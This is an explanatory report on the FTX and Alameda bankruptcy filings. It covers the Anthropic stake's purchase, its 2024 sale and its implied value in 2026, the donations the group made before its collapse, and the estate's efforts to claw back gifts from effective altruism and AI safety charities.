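# The FTX and Alameda bankruptcy schedules: the Anthropic stake and the donations made before the collapse

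## What are the FTX schedules and statements, and how far can they be trusted?

FTX was a group of cryptocurrency companies controlled by Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded it with Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Its main business was FTX.com, an exchange that opened in May 2019 and held money and tokens for customers outside the United States. Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried and Wang owned, speculated in cryptocurrency. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw and FTX could not pay them. On 11 November nearly all the companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under chapter 11, the part of US law that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. West Realm Shires Inc. filed on 14 November. The court handles the cases together as case number 22-11068.

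John J. Ray III, a restructuring specialist who had worked on Enron after its collapse, became chief executive of FTX on the day of the first bankruptcy filings. Six days later, he told the court in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022) that he had never seen "such a complete absence of trustworthy financial information".

Ray sorted the companies into four groups, which he called silos, to manage them. FTX Trading Ltd., registered in Antigua, headed the Dotcom group, which included FTX.com. West Realm Shires Inc. headed the American group, which included the exchange FTX US. The Alameda group traded and invested for its two owners, Bankman-Fried with 90% and Wang with 10%. The Ventures group, under Clifton Bay Investments LLC, held stakes in private companies. On paper, Alameda had financed most of those stakes. Clifton Bay's balance sheet for 30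 September 2022 shows $1.52 billion of assets and almost exactly as much owed to related companies, $1.4 billion of it to Alameda Research Ltd. Ray had no confidence in that balance sheet, which was produced while Bankman-Fried controlled the companies, but it helps explain why people speak of "Alameda's" investments when the shares were in another company's name.

Bankman-Fried was also one of the best-known donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Some of its donors pay for AI safety research because they think advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity and little other money goes into preventing it. Money from the FTX group went to organisations in this movement and to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. The bankruptcy forms are one of the few public sources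 of information on both the donations and the investment.

### The two forms

Section 521 of the Bankruptcy Code, *Debtor's duties*, requires a company in bankruptcy to file a schedule of its assets and liabilities and a statement of its financial affairs, including what it has recently done with its money, unless the court orders otherwise. Rule 1007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure sets out how to file them. Each FTX company that filed for bankruptcy, called a "debtor", prepared its own set. The debtors added a 28-page preface to the August 2023 versions, FTX's *Global Notes and Statements of Limitations, Methodology, and Disclaimers* (the "Global Notes"), which anyone quoting a figure from the forms should read first.

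The schedules list the debtor's property, creditors and contracts as of the petition date, the day it filed for bankruptcy. Schedule A/B lists property, Schedules D and E/F list creditors, and Schedule G lists contracts still in force. Question 15 of Schedule A/B covers shares in companies that do not trade on a stock exchange. The blank version in use when FTX failed is in the packet that opens with U.S. Courts' *Official Form 201 Voluntary Petition for Non-Individuals Filing for Bankruptcy* (2022). Each line under question 15 has room for the company's name, the percentage the debtor owns, a valuation method and a "current value".

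The Statement of Financial Affairs looks backwards. Three of its questions matter for Anthropic and the donations:

- Question 4 covers payments to insiders in the year before the filing. An insider is a director, an officer, anyone else in control of the company, a relative of such a person, or an affiliated company.
- Question 9 covers gifts and charitable contributions in the two years before the filing. The debtor gives the recipient's name, the dates, the value and any relationship between the two, but may leave out a recipient whose gifts come to less than $1,000 in all.
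- Question 13 covers any other transfer in the same two years outside the ordinary course of business.

These questions are from the 2025 version of U.S. Courts' *Official Form 207 Statement of Financial Affairs for Non-Individuals Filing for Bankruptcy*. U.S. Courts' *Official Form 207 (Committee Note)* (2025) lists only one change since FTX's bankruptcy, to the dollar minimums on lines 3 and 4, so the rules on gifts were the same for FTX. For nearly every FTX debtor, the two-year window for reporting gifts begins on 11 November 2020, and the form does not cover earlier gifts.

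The debtors tried to list each payment only once. They listed payments to charities under question 9, even those made in the last 90 days before bankruptcy, which question 3 covers. They used question 13 for certain payments to insiders between November 2020 and November 2021, which were too early for question 4. Anyone tracing a recipient therefore has to search several answers for each debtor that might have paid. Schedule G is also worth checking, because it can list gift agreements. In FTX's August 2023 filing for West Realm Shires Services Inc., a company in the American group, it lists one dated 27 June 2022 with the University of California, Berkeley Foundation. The entry is evidence of an agreement to give, but it doesn't show whether any money was paid.

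### Four rounds of filing

The debtors filed the first schedules and Statements on 14, 15 and 27 March 2023, in about 220 docket entries. On 27 June they filed an amended Schedule F, the list of unsecured debts, for some of the companies. On 31 July they restored some details they had redacted from the March forms, as a court order of 15 June required, but still identified customers only by code numbers. On 31 August they filed amended schedules and Statements, each of which entirely replaces its March version.

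The news stories of March 2023 relied on forms that the debtors have since replaced. A figure cited from "the FTX schedules" needs a date and a company name. Even the August forms are incomplete on their own, because FTX Trading's amended schedule refers back to the June filings for customer claims.

### What "sworn" is worth

Mary Cilia, the debtors' chief financial officer, signed the forms. Her 31 August declaration for FTX Trading covers the amended Schedules A/B, E/F and G. In it she declares, under penalty of perjury, "a reasonable belief that the information is true and correct". American law calls this an unsworn declaration, but a false one carries the same penalties as a false statement under oath. Calling the forms "sworn" therefore describes Cilia's legal risk fairly well, but it is a poor guide to their accuracy.

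According to the FTX notes, Cilia relied on the debtors' staff and advisers, and "has not (and could not have) personally verified" each statement and amount. The figures are unaudited and are not financial statements under US accounting rules. The debtors reserve the right to change them materially. If a form conflicts with the Global Notes, the notes prevail.

The reliability of the figures depends largely on the group. Some companies in the American and Dotcom groups had closed their books normally on 30 September 2022. Former employees and outside bookkeepers carried those accounts forward to 30 November, and the debtors then worked back to the petition date, using estimates where they had to. The Alameda and Ventures groups had no such accounts to start from. Their books were "either improperly maintained or not prepared". The people who had been responsible for them could not or would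 not help, and several, including Bankman-Fried, Wang and Alameda's former head Caroline Ellison, were under indictment or had pleaded guilty. The advisers built the entries from whatever records they could get. Several Alameda companies had shared one set of books, so the new managers had to decide which company had owned or paid what, and they concede that they may have chosen the wrong one.

This is awkward for the Anthropic investment because an investment list names Clifton Bay, a debtor in the Ventures group, as the holder of the stake.

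A purchase of shares or a large bank transfer leaves records with the bank and the other party, and managers who hoped to sell the shares or recover the money had good reason to record it, so the individual lines are not guesswork. Omissions are a more likely problem. The debtors left about $169.5 million of payments out of their answers to question 3 because the bank records did not show who had received them. They expected to find more payments to insiders, and their review of donations was unfinished. The answers to question 4 show money going out to insiders but do not account for anything that came back. The debtors also included doubtful cases there "out of an abundance of caution", so being listed does not settle a person's legal status.

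An entry that names a recipient, a date and an amount is therefore fairly good evidence that the payment was made. The entry is less reliable about which company paid, and a missing name is very weak evidence that no payment was made.

### Cost in the column for value

The "current value" column is unreliable for private investments. The debtors entered publicly traded securities at their market price on the petition date and left the value of their own subsidiaries undetermined. They listed all other investments at "the funded amount or recorded cost", meaning what the group had paid. Alameda's stake in Anthropic therefore counts as the roughly $500 million it invested, whether the company had since failed or multiplied in value. The debtors judged that getting new valuations of all their assets just for the forms would cost the estate too much.

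FTX Trading's August schedule lists, under other property, a right to receive about 347 million SUI tokens, a cryptocurrency for which the debtors had no market price on the petition date. The schedule gives a funded amount of $500 for this right. It also lists 31 subsidiaries that FTX Trading owned outright, all of undetermined value, with a total of $0.00.

### A total of $10.3 billion

The totals are more likely to mislead than single lines. FTX Trading, the company behind FTX.com, went bankrupt because it could not repay its customers, yet the summary page of its August schedules gives assets of $10,305,304,961.85 and liabilities of $905,426,794.08, an apparent surplus of about $9.4 billion.

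Almost all of the assets, $10.25 billion, stand under "other property of any kind not already listed". The pages attached to the schedule itemise them, and adding up the lines gives this picture:

| What makes up FTX Trading's scheduled assets | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Debts of Alameda Research Ltd. | 9,533.7 |
| Debts of 17 other companies in the group | 679.4 |
| Receivables on the founders' exchange accounts | 37.1 |
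| Prepayments, largely for sponsorship and advertising | 28.8 |
| Cash | 25.8 |
| Other | 0.5 |
| Total | 10,305.3 |

About 99% of the total, $10.21 billion, is money that other FTX companies owed to FTX Trading. The rest is about $92 million. The debtors entered these debts at book value and warn that the sums they finally collect may differ materially.

The total also leaves out any amount listed as "undetermined", which includes all of FTX Trading's cryptocurrency. The schedule gives the quantity of each token and usually a price, for example 391 bitcoin worth $6.6 million on the petition date, but enters the value as undetermined. FTX Trading's largest debt, what it owed its customers, is also undetermined, so the $905 million of liabilities excludes it. At least $605 million of those liabilities is again owed to companies inside the group.

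In the Global Notes, the debtors say that a surplus or shortfall of assets on the forms is not an admission that a company was solvent or insolvent. This caution also applies to West Realm Shires Services, whose August schedules show $134.4 million of assets and $313.8 million of liabilities, each "plus undetermined amounts". The debtors give "the exclusion of intercompany balances" as one reason for the caution, although the August schedules include those balances. The phrase may be left over from an earlier version.

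On 17 March 2023 FTX announced that it had given the official committee of unsecured creditors a presentation summarising the newly filed schedules and statements for the whole group (FTX, 2023). *Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX had a gargantuan $7 billion hole* (Hill, 2023) reported that the presentation listed about $4.8 billion of assets and about $11.6 billion of debts, almost all owed to customers. The advisers described the figures as unaudited and subject to change, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Firms Had $6.8B Hole in Balance Sheet at Time of Bankruptcy* (2023).

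FTX Trading's August form lists more than twice the assets that the March summary lists for the entire group. Most of the difference comes from debts between companies in the group. The $9.5 billion that Alameda owed FTX Trading is an asset of one company and a liability of the other, so it cancels out in a total for the whole group. Alameda couldn't have paid it anyway, since the debt is about double the combined assets of all the companies in the March summary. The $6.8 billion gap in the March summary is a rough figure, but it is a far better guide to the shortfall customers faced in November 2022 than any single company's total.

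## What do the filings show about the Anthropic stake, and what became of it?

Bankman-Fried put about $500 million into Anthropic in October 2021, when the company had some 40 staff and had not yet released Claude. Its first funding round, that May, had raised $124 million, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", 2026). *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that mutual acquaintances had put him in touch with Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to start Anthropic and shared Bankman-Fried's worries about powerful AI.

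### The holder, the SAFE and the shares

The main facts were public before the debtors filed their first schedules in March 2023. A list of the FTX group's investments shows $499,999,900 for Anthropic, the second-largest single entry. The entry names Clifton Bay Investments LLC, formerly Alameda Research Ventures LLC, as the investor and describes the structure as a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity. A SAFE investor pays immediately and receives shares later, usually when the company next raises money by selling shares at a set price. Many entries also give the company's valuation, but the Anthropic entry doesn't.

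In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic*, outsiders wondered whether Bankman-Fried held the shares himself, and one cited a press report that valued Anthropic at $4 billion. A commenter thought that "getting anything like dollar-for-dollar on those shares" would be very hard. The guess about ownership was close, since Bankman-Fried owned about two-thirds of Clifton Bay.

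The schedules list private investments at cost, so they could add little to this beyond the chief financial officer's signature. Three months after the first schedules, Semafor's *FTX's big AI bet could help bail out customers* still said only that FTX "appeared to own" $500 million of Anthropic stock.

The papers from the 2024 sale of the stake largely remove the doubt about which debtor owned it. In Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), which Ray signed for the seller, Clifton Bay warrants that it owns the shares and has not sold or converted any of them. Anthropic also had to be a party to the transfer papers, and it would presumably have noticed if the wrong company was selling.

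The sale agreement also shows why the investment appears as a SAFE in some documents, including the investment list, and as Series B preferred stock in others. It defines the shares for sale as Series B preferred, but the first two documents it lists as governing the investment are an "M-SAFE Purchase Agreement" and an "M-SAFE", both dated 5 October 2021. The parties amended the purchase agreement on 4 March and 27 April 2022. So Alameda's venture company paid for a promise of shares in 2021, which became preferred shares when Anthropic held its Series B round in 2022.

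The two dates have also led to two versions of the story in the press. Techopedia's *FTX Plans to Sell $1.4B Stake in AI Startup Anthropic* reports that Bankman-Fried invested about $530 million in April 2022. The April date fits the second amendment, but the investment list supports the lower sum.

Huxiu reports that court papers list the holding as 44,539,240 shares. At $499,999,900 for the whole holding, the price was about $11.23 a share. The shares initially made up 13.56% of Anthropic, which implies the whole company was worth about $3.7 billion, so the forum thread's estimate of $4 billion was close.

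### A failed sale and a criminal trial

The estate first tried to sell its Anthropic shares in the summer of 2023. Semafor reported that June that Perella Weinberg, the estate's investment bank, was offering investors hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them. The attempt stalled because bidders took a long time to vet Anthropic, according to FinanceFeeds' *FTX cleared to sell $1 billion stake in AI outfit Anthropic*.

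Before the estate tried again, Bankman-Fried went on trial in New York for fraud. Anthropic's valuation was climbing, and his lawyers hoped to present the investment as proof of his business judgement. Huxiu recounts that prosecutors wrote to the judge asking him to bar evidence of Anthropic's then-current value. They argued that Bankman-Fried had taken customers' money without permission, and that a profit on something he bought with it had no bearing on whether he had permission. A rising share price might still have led jurors to think that nobody would lose anything in the end.

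Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected that reasoning when he sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years on 28 March 2024. He compared it to the reasoning of a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence because he can now pay it back. Six days earlier, the estate had signed the agreement to sell most of the Anthropic shares.

### The sales of 2024

FTX's lawyers had asked the bankruptcy court at the start of February for permission to sell the stake. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* reported that their motion put the holding at 7.84% of Anthropic and proposed selling it by auction or privately. The lawyers redacted the price they had in mind to protect their bargaining position with bidders. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* quotes their request to be free to sell "all or portions of Anthropic Shares at different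 times".

Judge John Dorsey agreed on 22 February. According to Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024), Anthropic had recently been in talks to raise money at a valuation of $18.4 billion, though another report put the figure at $15 billion. At either valuation, the stake was worth more than $1 billion.

Other people had grounds to claim the shares or their value. Customers could argue that their deposits had paid for them, and the criminal court later ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit $11 billion. The bankruptcy court's order of 29 February allowed the estate to sell the shares "free and clear" of such claims, which means that the buyer gets clean title and a rival claimant normally has to pursue the proceeds instead. Few investors would have put hundreds of millions of dollars into property bought with stolen money without that protection.

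The agreement of 22 March 2024 covers the sale of 29,465,891 shares to 24 buyers at $30.0045 each, about $884 million in total. ATIC Third International Investment Company, an arm of the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, bought more than half of them for $500 million, as much as Alameda had paid for the whole holding. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, spent $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity spent $45 million. Craig Falls, who signed as an individual, spent $20 million. The Ford Foundation spent $5 million, and the smallest buyer, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, spent $1 million.

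Until the court approved the sale, the contract let the estate bring in a new buyer at a higher price and reduce the existing buyers' shares, starting with those paying the least. Buyers facing a cut could keep their shares by raising their own price. Later accounts still list 24 buyers and a total of $884 million, so it seems nobody outbid them.

The estate sold the rest about two months later, again at about $30 a share. Cryptonewz's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* reported that the venture capital firm G Squared bought 4.5 million of the roughly 15 million remaining shares. According to a report that Binance carried, G Squared paid about $135 million, and more than a dozen other investors bought the remainder. They included Fund FG-BLU, which had also bought shares in March.

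Subtracting the March shares from the full holding leaves 15,073,349 shares, which at $30 each come to $452 million, matching the sum reported for the second sale. The whole stake brought in about $1.34 billion, about $836 million more than it cost. Jane Street paid about $100 million in the March round, according to the sale agreement, and no single buyer spent close to $1.34 billion. Grigera Naón's preview of Anthropic's flotation wrongly attributes the entire purchase to Jane Street.

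### What the same shares would be worth in 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Two very different figures have circulated for the value of FTX's former stake.

The larger one is $117.6 billion. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) calculated it in October as 7.84% of $1.5 trillion, a valuation investors were then discussing. The article acknowledges that this ignores any shares Anthropic issued after 2024. That is a serious omission, because Anthropic raised a great deal of money in those years.

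A company usually raises money by creating new shares. Existing shareholders keep their shares, but these become a smaller percentage of the total, which is called dilution. The FTX stake had already been diluted by early 2024. If its 44.5 million shares were 13.56% of Anthropic at first and 7.84% in early 2024, the company's total grew from about 328 million shares to about 568 million. The stake's percentage fell by more than 40% while the price per share nearly tripled. Dilution doesn't necessarily make shareholders poorer, since new investors bring in money, but it does mean that an old percentage can't be applied to a new valuation.

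The smaller figure, about $43.3 billion, comes from Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-written news story that multiplies the number of shares held by the first day's closing price of $97.17. But 44.54 million shares at that price are worth $4.33 billion, a tenth of the published figure. The published figure is right only if Anthropic had split its shares, giving holders about ten new shares for each old one. A split changes the number and price of shares but not the value of anyone's holding.

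The flotation terms make a share split almost certain, though the story does not mention one. A price of $78 a share would have valued Anthropic at roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Grigera Naón, which implies about 18 billion shares. Without a split, the total would have grown from 568 million to 18 billion in under three years, and investors who arrived after early 2024 would own about 97% of the company. That is not believable, because the valuation was rising so fast that each new share cost far more than the last. A ten-for-one split would reduce the growth to about threefold. The $35 billion in the article's headline also supports a split, because it is what 445 million shares would fetch at $78.

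| | Original investment | Sales in 2024 | Close on 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the stake, before the split | 44.5 million | 44.5 million | 44.5 million |
| Price per pre-split share | $11.23 | $30.00 | $971.70 |
| Value of the stake | $0.5 billion | $1.34 billion | $43.3 billion |
| Portion of Anthropic | 13.56% | 7.84% | about 2.5% |
| All Anthropic shares, before the split | 328 million | 568 million | about 1.8 billion |

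The last column assumes a split of exactly ten for one and the last two rows are approximate, but no plausible correction would raise the stake's value to the $117.6 billion that EconoTimes estimated. By the time Anthropic went public, the old FTX shares were about 2.5% of the company, not 7.84%. Even at the $1.5 trillion valuation that EconoTimes used, they would have been worth about $37 billion, less than a third of its estimate.

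The $43.3 billion figure is calculated correctly, but it is a paper value, because selling 445 million shares on the first day would have pushed the price below that day's close.

### Did the estate sell too early?

The shares closed at about 32 times what the estate had received for them, a difference of about $42 billion. That is more than three times the $11.6 billion that the whole group owed, according to the March 2023 summary. Grigera Naón reports that Bankman-Fried, who is not a neutral judge of the sale, has complained about it to the *New York Times*.

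The argument for selling is that the estate's job was to raise money for creditors who had been waiting since November 2022, many of them customers who had never agreed to invest in anything. The stake was a minority holding in a private company, contracts limited who could buy it, and the first attempt to sell it had failed. The price of $30 a share valued Anthropic at about $17 billion, within the range reported that February, so the buyers did not get an obvious bargain. No one could have known in 2024 that this holding would be the one to rise so sharply. The same investment list includes about $185 million of shares in and loans to Voyager Digital, a crypto lender that went bankrupt four months before FTX did.

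Keeping the stake would also have been a lopsided bet for the creditors, because what a bankrupt company owes them is largely fixed. The estate's repayment plan set customers' claims at November 2022 prices, which some customers asked the court to reject. Creditors would have borne the loss if Anthropic had failed, but if it succeeded beyond what was needed to pay them, much of the gain could have gone to others, including the group's former owners or the government. On the first day of trading alone, the old stake's paper value fell by more than $6 billion between the opening price of $111.50 and the close, nearly five times what the estate had received for it.

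These are good reasons to sell a large part of the stake in 2024, but weaker reasons to sell all of it. By February the estate had $6.4 billion in cash, and in its motion it had asked for the freedom to sell in portions at different times. It then sold everything within about three months at nearly the same price. Creditors who wanted to stay invested could not easily have used their payments to buy Anthropic shares, because the sale was open only to investors who met the legal tests for wealth and experience. If the estate had kept a tenth of its shares, they would have been worth about $4.3 billion at the close on 19 November 2026, more than three times what it received for the whole stake.

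## Which donations do the filings show, and what do they leave out?

The bankruptcy forms show much less giving than took place. According to AMBCrypto, the debtors' March 2023 summary for the creditors' committee shows $25 million in donations, including political ones. The money came from three of the group's four silos. Cryptoeazy's *FTX debtors report $11.6B in claims, $4.8B in assets* (2023) adds that the debtors had only "limited information" on donations in cryptocurrency.

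That total cannot be complete. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several of effective altruism's main organisations, has since returned $26.8 million that it received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. That is more than the March summary shows for all recipients combined over two years.

The best-known donation figures come from documents other than the answers to question 9, the obvious place to look. Court motions, settlement papers and recipients' own announcements are the sources for the payments to AI safety organisations, and trial exhibits are the main source for the political gifts. These documents are good evidence that the payments were made, but they don't show what any company entered under question 9, or whether it listed the gifts at all.

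### Why question 9 is incomplete

In the Global Notes of August 2023, FTX explains that the debtors listed donations as their books recorded them. The debtors were still checking whether payments labelled as gifts really were gifts, and looking for gifts recorded under other labels.

The answers to question 9 also exclude donations that some debtors made on behalf of others, because the research into these gifts was unfinished. This omission could be large, since Alameda routinely paid for things that other companies in the group bought. The investigation of gifts in cryptocurrency and other non-cash property was also unfinished.

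Other gifts are missing because the giver was not a debtor. The group publicly presented itself as a donor through the FTX Foundation, later renamed FTX Philanthropy, which did not file for bankruptcy and so never had to fill in a Statement. If a debtor gave money to the foundation and the foundation passed it to a charity, the debtor's Statement might show the gift to the foundation, but it would not show the charity that received the money.

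The foundation's money came from the debtors. The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Robert Cleary, as examiner in 2024 to review the investigations into FTX. *FTX Examiners Initial Report* (Cleary, 2024) describes foundation bank accounts holding $10 million, all of it from three group companies. The estate recovered that money in April 2023. FTX had publicly promised the foundation at least 1% of its fee revenue, but the grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the companies' own.

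Alameda's answer to question 9 can also leave out gifts that executives made with money it had lent them. Alameda had lent $1 billion to Bankman-Fried, $543 million to Singh and $55 million to Ryan Salame, who ran FTX's Bahamian company, according to Cryptonewz (2022). If Alameda lent Singh $1 million and he gave it to a campaign group, Alameda's books would show a loan to Singh, and Singh would be the donor, so Alameda could answer question 9 accurately without mentioning the group.

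### Political gifts

Most of the known political money went through executives. On 17 October 2023, while Singh was testifying at Bankman-Fried's trial, prosecutors produced lists of gifts totaling about $230 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Evidence shows Bankman-Fried and associates gave $230M to friends, family, politicians, PACs*. Bankman-Fried's own list came to more than $133 million, of which $119 million was political. Politicians of both parties typically got a little under $6,000 each. The large sums went to political groups that face looser limits, including Protect Our Future and House Majority PAC. Guarding Against Pandemics, which Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel co-founded, received $17.5 million.

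A separate list headed "FTX US" came to only $1.7 million in political gifts. If the heading means that the company itself was the donor, this is the only list reported by name that question 9 would clearly cover.

The $230 million total for gifts is probably too high. It appears to include $40 million from Singh and $10 million from Alameda's former head Caroline Ellison to Anthropic. Both invested in Anthropic's 2022 funding round, so these were share purchases. Without that $50 million, the lists come to about $180 million. CryptoSlate also mistakes Alameda's $499 million investment in Anthropic for a donation.

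Tax records support some of the entries. One Nation, a group aligned with the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell, does not have to name its donors. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) obtained One Nation's 2022 tax return, which shows contributions of $10 million and $5.5 million. CREW's *Mitch McConnell-tied dark money group bolstered by millions from FTX fraudsters* matches these contributions to payments that prosecutors attributed to Bankman-Fried and Salame.

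The estate wrote to politicians and campaign groups in February 2023 asking for the money back, Schwartz (2023) reported in *Fortune*. By the time of a later court filing, it had recovered about $14 million of Bankman-Fried's political donations, according to The New York Sun's *$14 Million of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Political Donations Has Been Recovered*. That is a small part of the $119 million on his list. Campaign committees have often spent everything by election day, leaving the estate little to collect.

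### From $25 million to more than 1,200 donations

By the spring of 2024 the estate's lawyers had a much longer record of the charitable gifts, and they gave the examiner a list of over 1,200 donations by the FTX group. Cleary does not give the list's total value, but he reports that the lawyers contacted over 300 non-profits that had together received more than $200 million.

| Document | What the figure covers | Total |
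|---|---|---|
| Debtors' summary, March 2023 | Charitable and political donations from three silos | $25 million |
| Trial exhibit, October 2023 | Mainly executives' gifts, most of them political, and apparently some investments | about $230 million |
| Examiner's report, May 2024 | Donations to the 300 or more non-profits the lawyers contacted | over $200 million |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count some gifts twice. The examiner's figure is at least eight times the March figure, even though it mostly leaves out campaigns and political parties. The lawyers' search covered gifts by the foundation as well as by the debtors, and it had run for another year. The gaps the debtors acknowledged in question 9 would explain some of the remaining difference, but nobody has published a reconciliation of the two figures.

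### How clawback works

A bankrupt company's managers can undo certain payments it made before the bankruptcy and share the money among creditors. Recipients of FTX grants worried at first about the rule on preferences, which are payments that let one creditor do better than the rest by paying off its debt shortly before the company fails. The rule covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, or a year if the creditor is an insider, so in November 2022 many grantees were checking whether their money had arrived before or after mid-August.

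The rule fits gifts poorly, since a gift doesn't usually pay off a debt. A payment under a binding pledge might count.

The rule on fraudulent transfers is a much greater risk to a charity. Under section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, the estate can recover a payment made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company intended to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. A donor gets little or nothing in return for a gift, so the main question on the second ground is whether the company was insolvent at the time. The estate can also use state laws, which usually reach back four years. It generally had two years from the filing, until November 2024, to bring its claims.

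The word "fraudulent" is misleading here because it describes the company's conduct, not the charity's. A charity can act honestly and still have to repay the money, so receiving a gift from FTX or appearing on one of its lists is not evidence of wrongdoing.

A recipient that acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that it gave the company something of value in exchange. A law firm that charged FTX a fair fee has this defence, but a charity that spent its grant on research generally doesn't, however good the research was, because none of it is available to pay creditors. It is hard to see how a court would put a price on the better reputation that some people argued FTX had bought with its gifts, or why the customers should pay for it.

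People a charity pays with its grant have more protection than the charity itself. If an employee did the work in good faith and didn't know the grant could be challenged, the estate can't recover the salary from the employee.

Congress has given some protection to charitable gifts, but not to gifts like these. A donation of up to 15% of the donor's income for the year is normally safe from a claim that the donor got too little in return. The Bankruptcy Code limits this protection to gifts by a "natural person" (a human being), so it does not cover a company's gifts. Nor does the protection apply if the claim is that the donor meant to cheat creditors. An executive who gave in his own name is a natural person, but the estate could argue that the money belonged to the company.

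### Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures repaid everything it had received in 2022. In late 2023 Habryka, in *Habryka's quick takes*, drew attention to a motion to approve a settlement of about $22.5 million with the American charity. The estate agreed not to pursue another $2.7 million or so that the charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter thought the estate would probably have lost on the 2018 payments, which were more than four years old when FTX went bankrupt. It would also have been harder to prove that Alameda was insolvent that early.

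The published figures agree, although they puzzled Habryka at first. Effective Ventures announced that its two charities had paid a total of $26,786,503. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, reported that the British charity had returned $4,246,503. The difference is $22.54 million, which matches the figure for the American charity.

Most of the American charity's money had been meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and online forum, and for Longview, which advises large donors. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. About $750,000 each was to go to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety research among other things, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. Effective Ventures told donors that it had already secured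 the money for the settlements and would not use new donations to pay them.

Paying back 100% is an expensive way to settle, which suggests that the charities' lawyers saw little chance of winning. The same commenter concluded this too, but thought it possible that Effective Ventures expected to do better in court and decided that the damage to its reputation would outweigh the savings. The settlement also had some value for others. In its motion, the estate said that suing many of the smaller recipients to whom the American charity had passed money on would not be economical, and that they might have extra defences.

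### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, refused to cooperate voluntarily with the FTX estate. It had received at least $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022, according to the estate's motion of 25 October 2023, which Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported the same day.

According to the estate's motion, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*, the estate had asked the centre for an account of the money, but a telephone call on 22 August 2023 and emails from 2 to 6 October did not lead to an agreement. The estate said it sent a formal request for further talks on 10 October and the centre did not reply. PYMNTS asked the centre for its version of events and had received no answer by the time of publication.

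The motion requested information under Rule 2004, which lets an estate demand documents from almost anyone who has dealt with the bankrupt company. It was not a lawsuit for the $6.5 million, and the estate did not have to show that the centre had done anything wrong. A charity that expects a claim may also have sound legal reasons for not volunteering its records.

The timing of the payments still weakens the centre's position. The centre received all of them within about six months of the bankruptcy, well within the two-year limit, and the estate would have found it easier to prove that FTX was insolvent in the summer of 2022 than in 2018.

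Cleary reports that the estate's lawyers filed a motion to compel against only one charity. He does not name it, but the description fits the Center for AI Safety. He also does not say how the motion ended, or whether the charity returned any money.

### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center studies how to make machine-learning systems act as their designers intend. At the end of 2022, before the debtors had filed any Statements, it announced that it planned to return a $1.25 million grant. In a statement quoted by Banking Dive, it said the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors".

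The wording in brackets is reasonably cautious, because the grant came from the FTX Foundation, which was not bankrupt. The estate would have had to trace the money back to a debtor before recovering it. The announcement is good evidence of the grant and of what the centre intended to do, but not that it has repaid the money. In February 2023, the University of Toronto also said it would return a research grant of nearly $500,000.

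### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure, which Oliver Habryka heads, runs the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. It was legally part of another non-profit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which received grants on its behalf. By Lightcone's account, it got about $4 million from FTX and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on the two sites and on shared offices.

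Lightcone says it offered the estate at least $700,000, a large part of its cash and other assets, and that the estate rejected the offer without naming a figure of its own. The estate then sued. Its complaint lists payments that the foundation or FTX Trading made on six dates from 3 March to 3 October 2022. Three of them fell in the 90 days before the bankruptcy.

The two sides also disagree about how much Lightcone received, and Lightcone rejects a figure of $5 million. Separately, North Dimension, an Alameda subsidiary, had put money with an escrow company, which holds funds for the parties to a purchase until the deal is complete. Lightcone says the escrow company could not reach North Dimension after the collapse and asked Lightcone how to return the money. Lightcone says it passed on the contact details it had.

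Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why Lightcone hadn't repaid everything, as Effective Ventures did. The comparison is a little unfair, because Effective Ventures got the money elsewhere, while Lightcone says it had less than about $1 million to offer. Still, spending a grant on its intended purpose is not a defence in itself. It mainly affects how much the estate can collect, and a creditor waiting for repayment has no obvious reason to put Lightcone's projects ahead of their own savings.

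### What the estate recovered from charities

Most charities that paid did so without a lawsuit. According to Cleary, the estate had collected about $70 million this way from over 50 non-profits by March 2024. If all of them were among the 300 or more that the lawyers had contacted, roughly a sixth of the organisations had returned about a third of the money. The lawyers began with the largest gifts and worked down, which would explain why the share of money returned was higher than the share of organisations that paid. Some negotiations were about whether the money had come from the FTX group.

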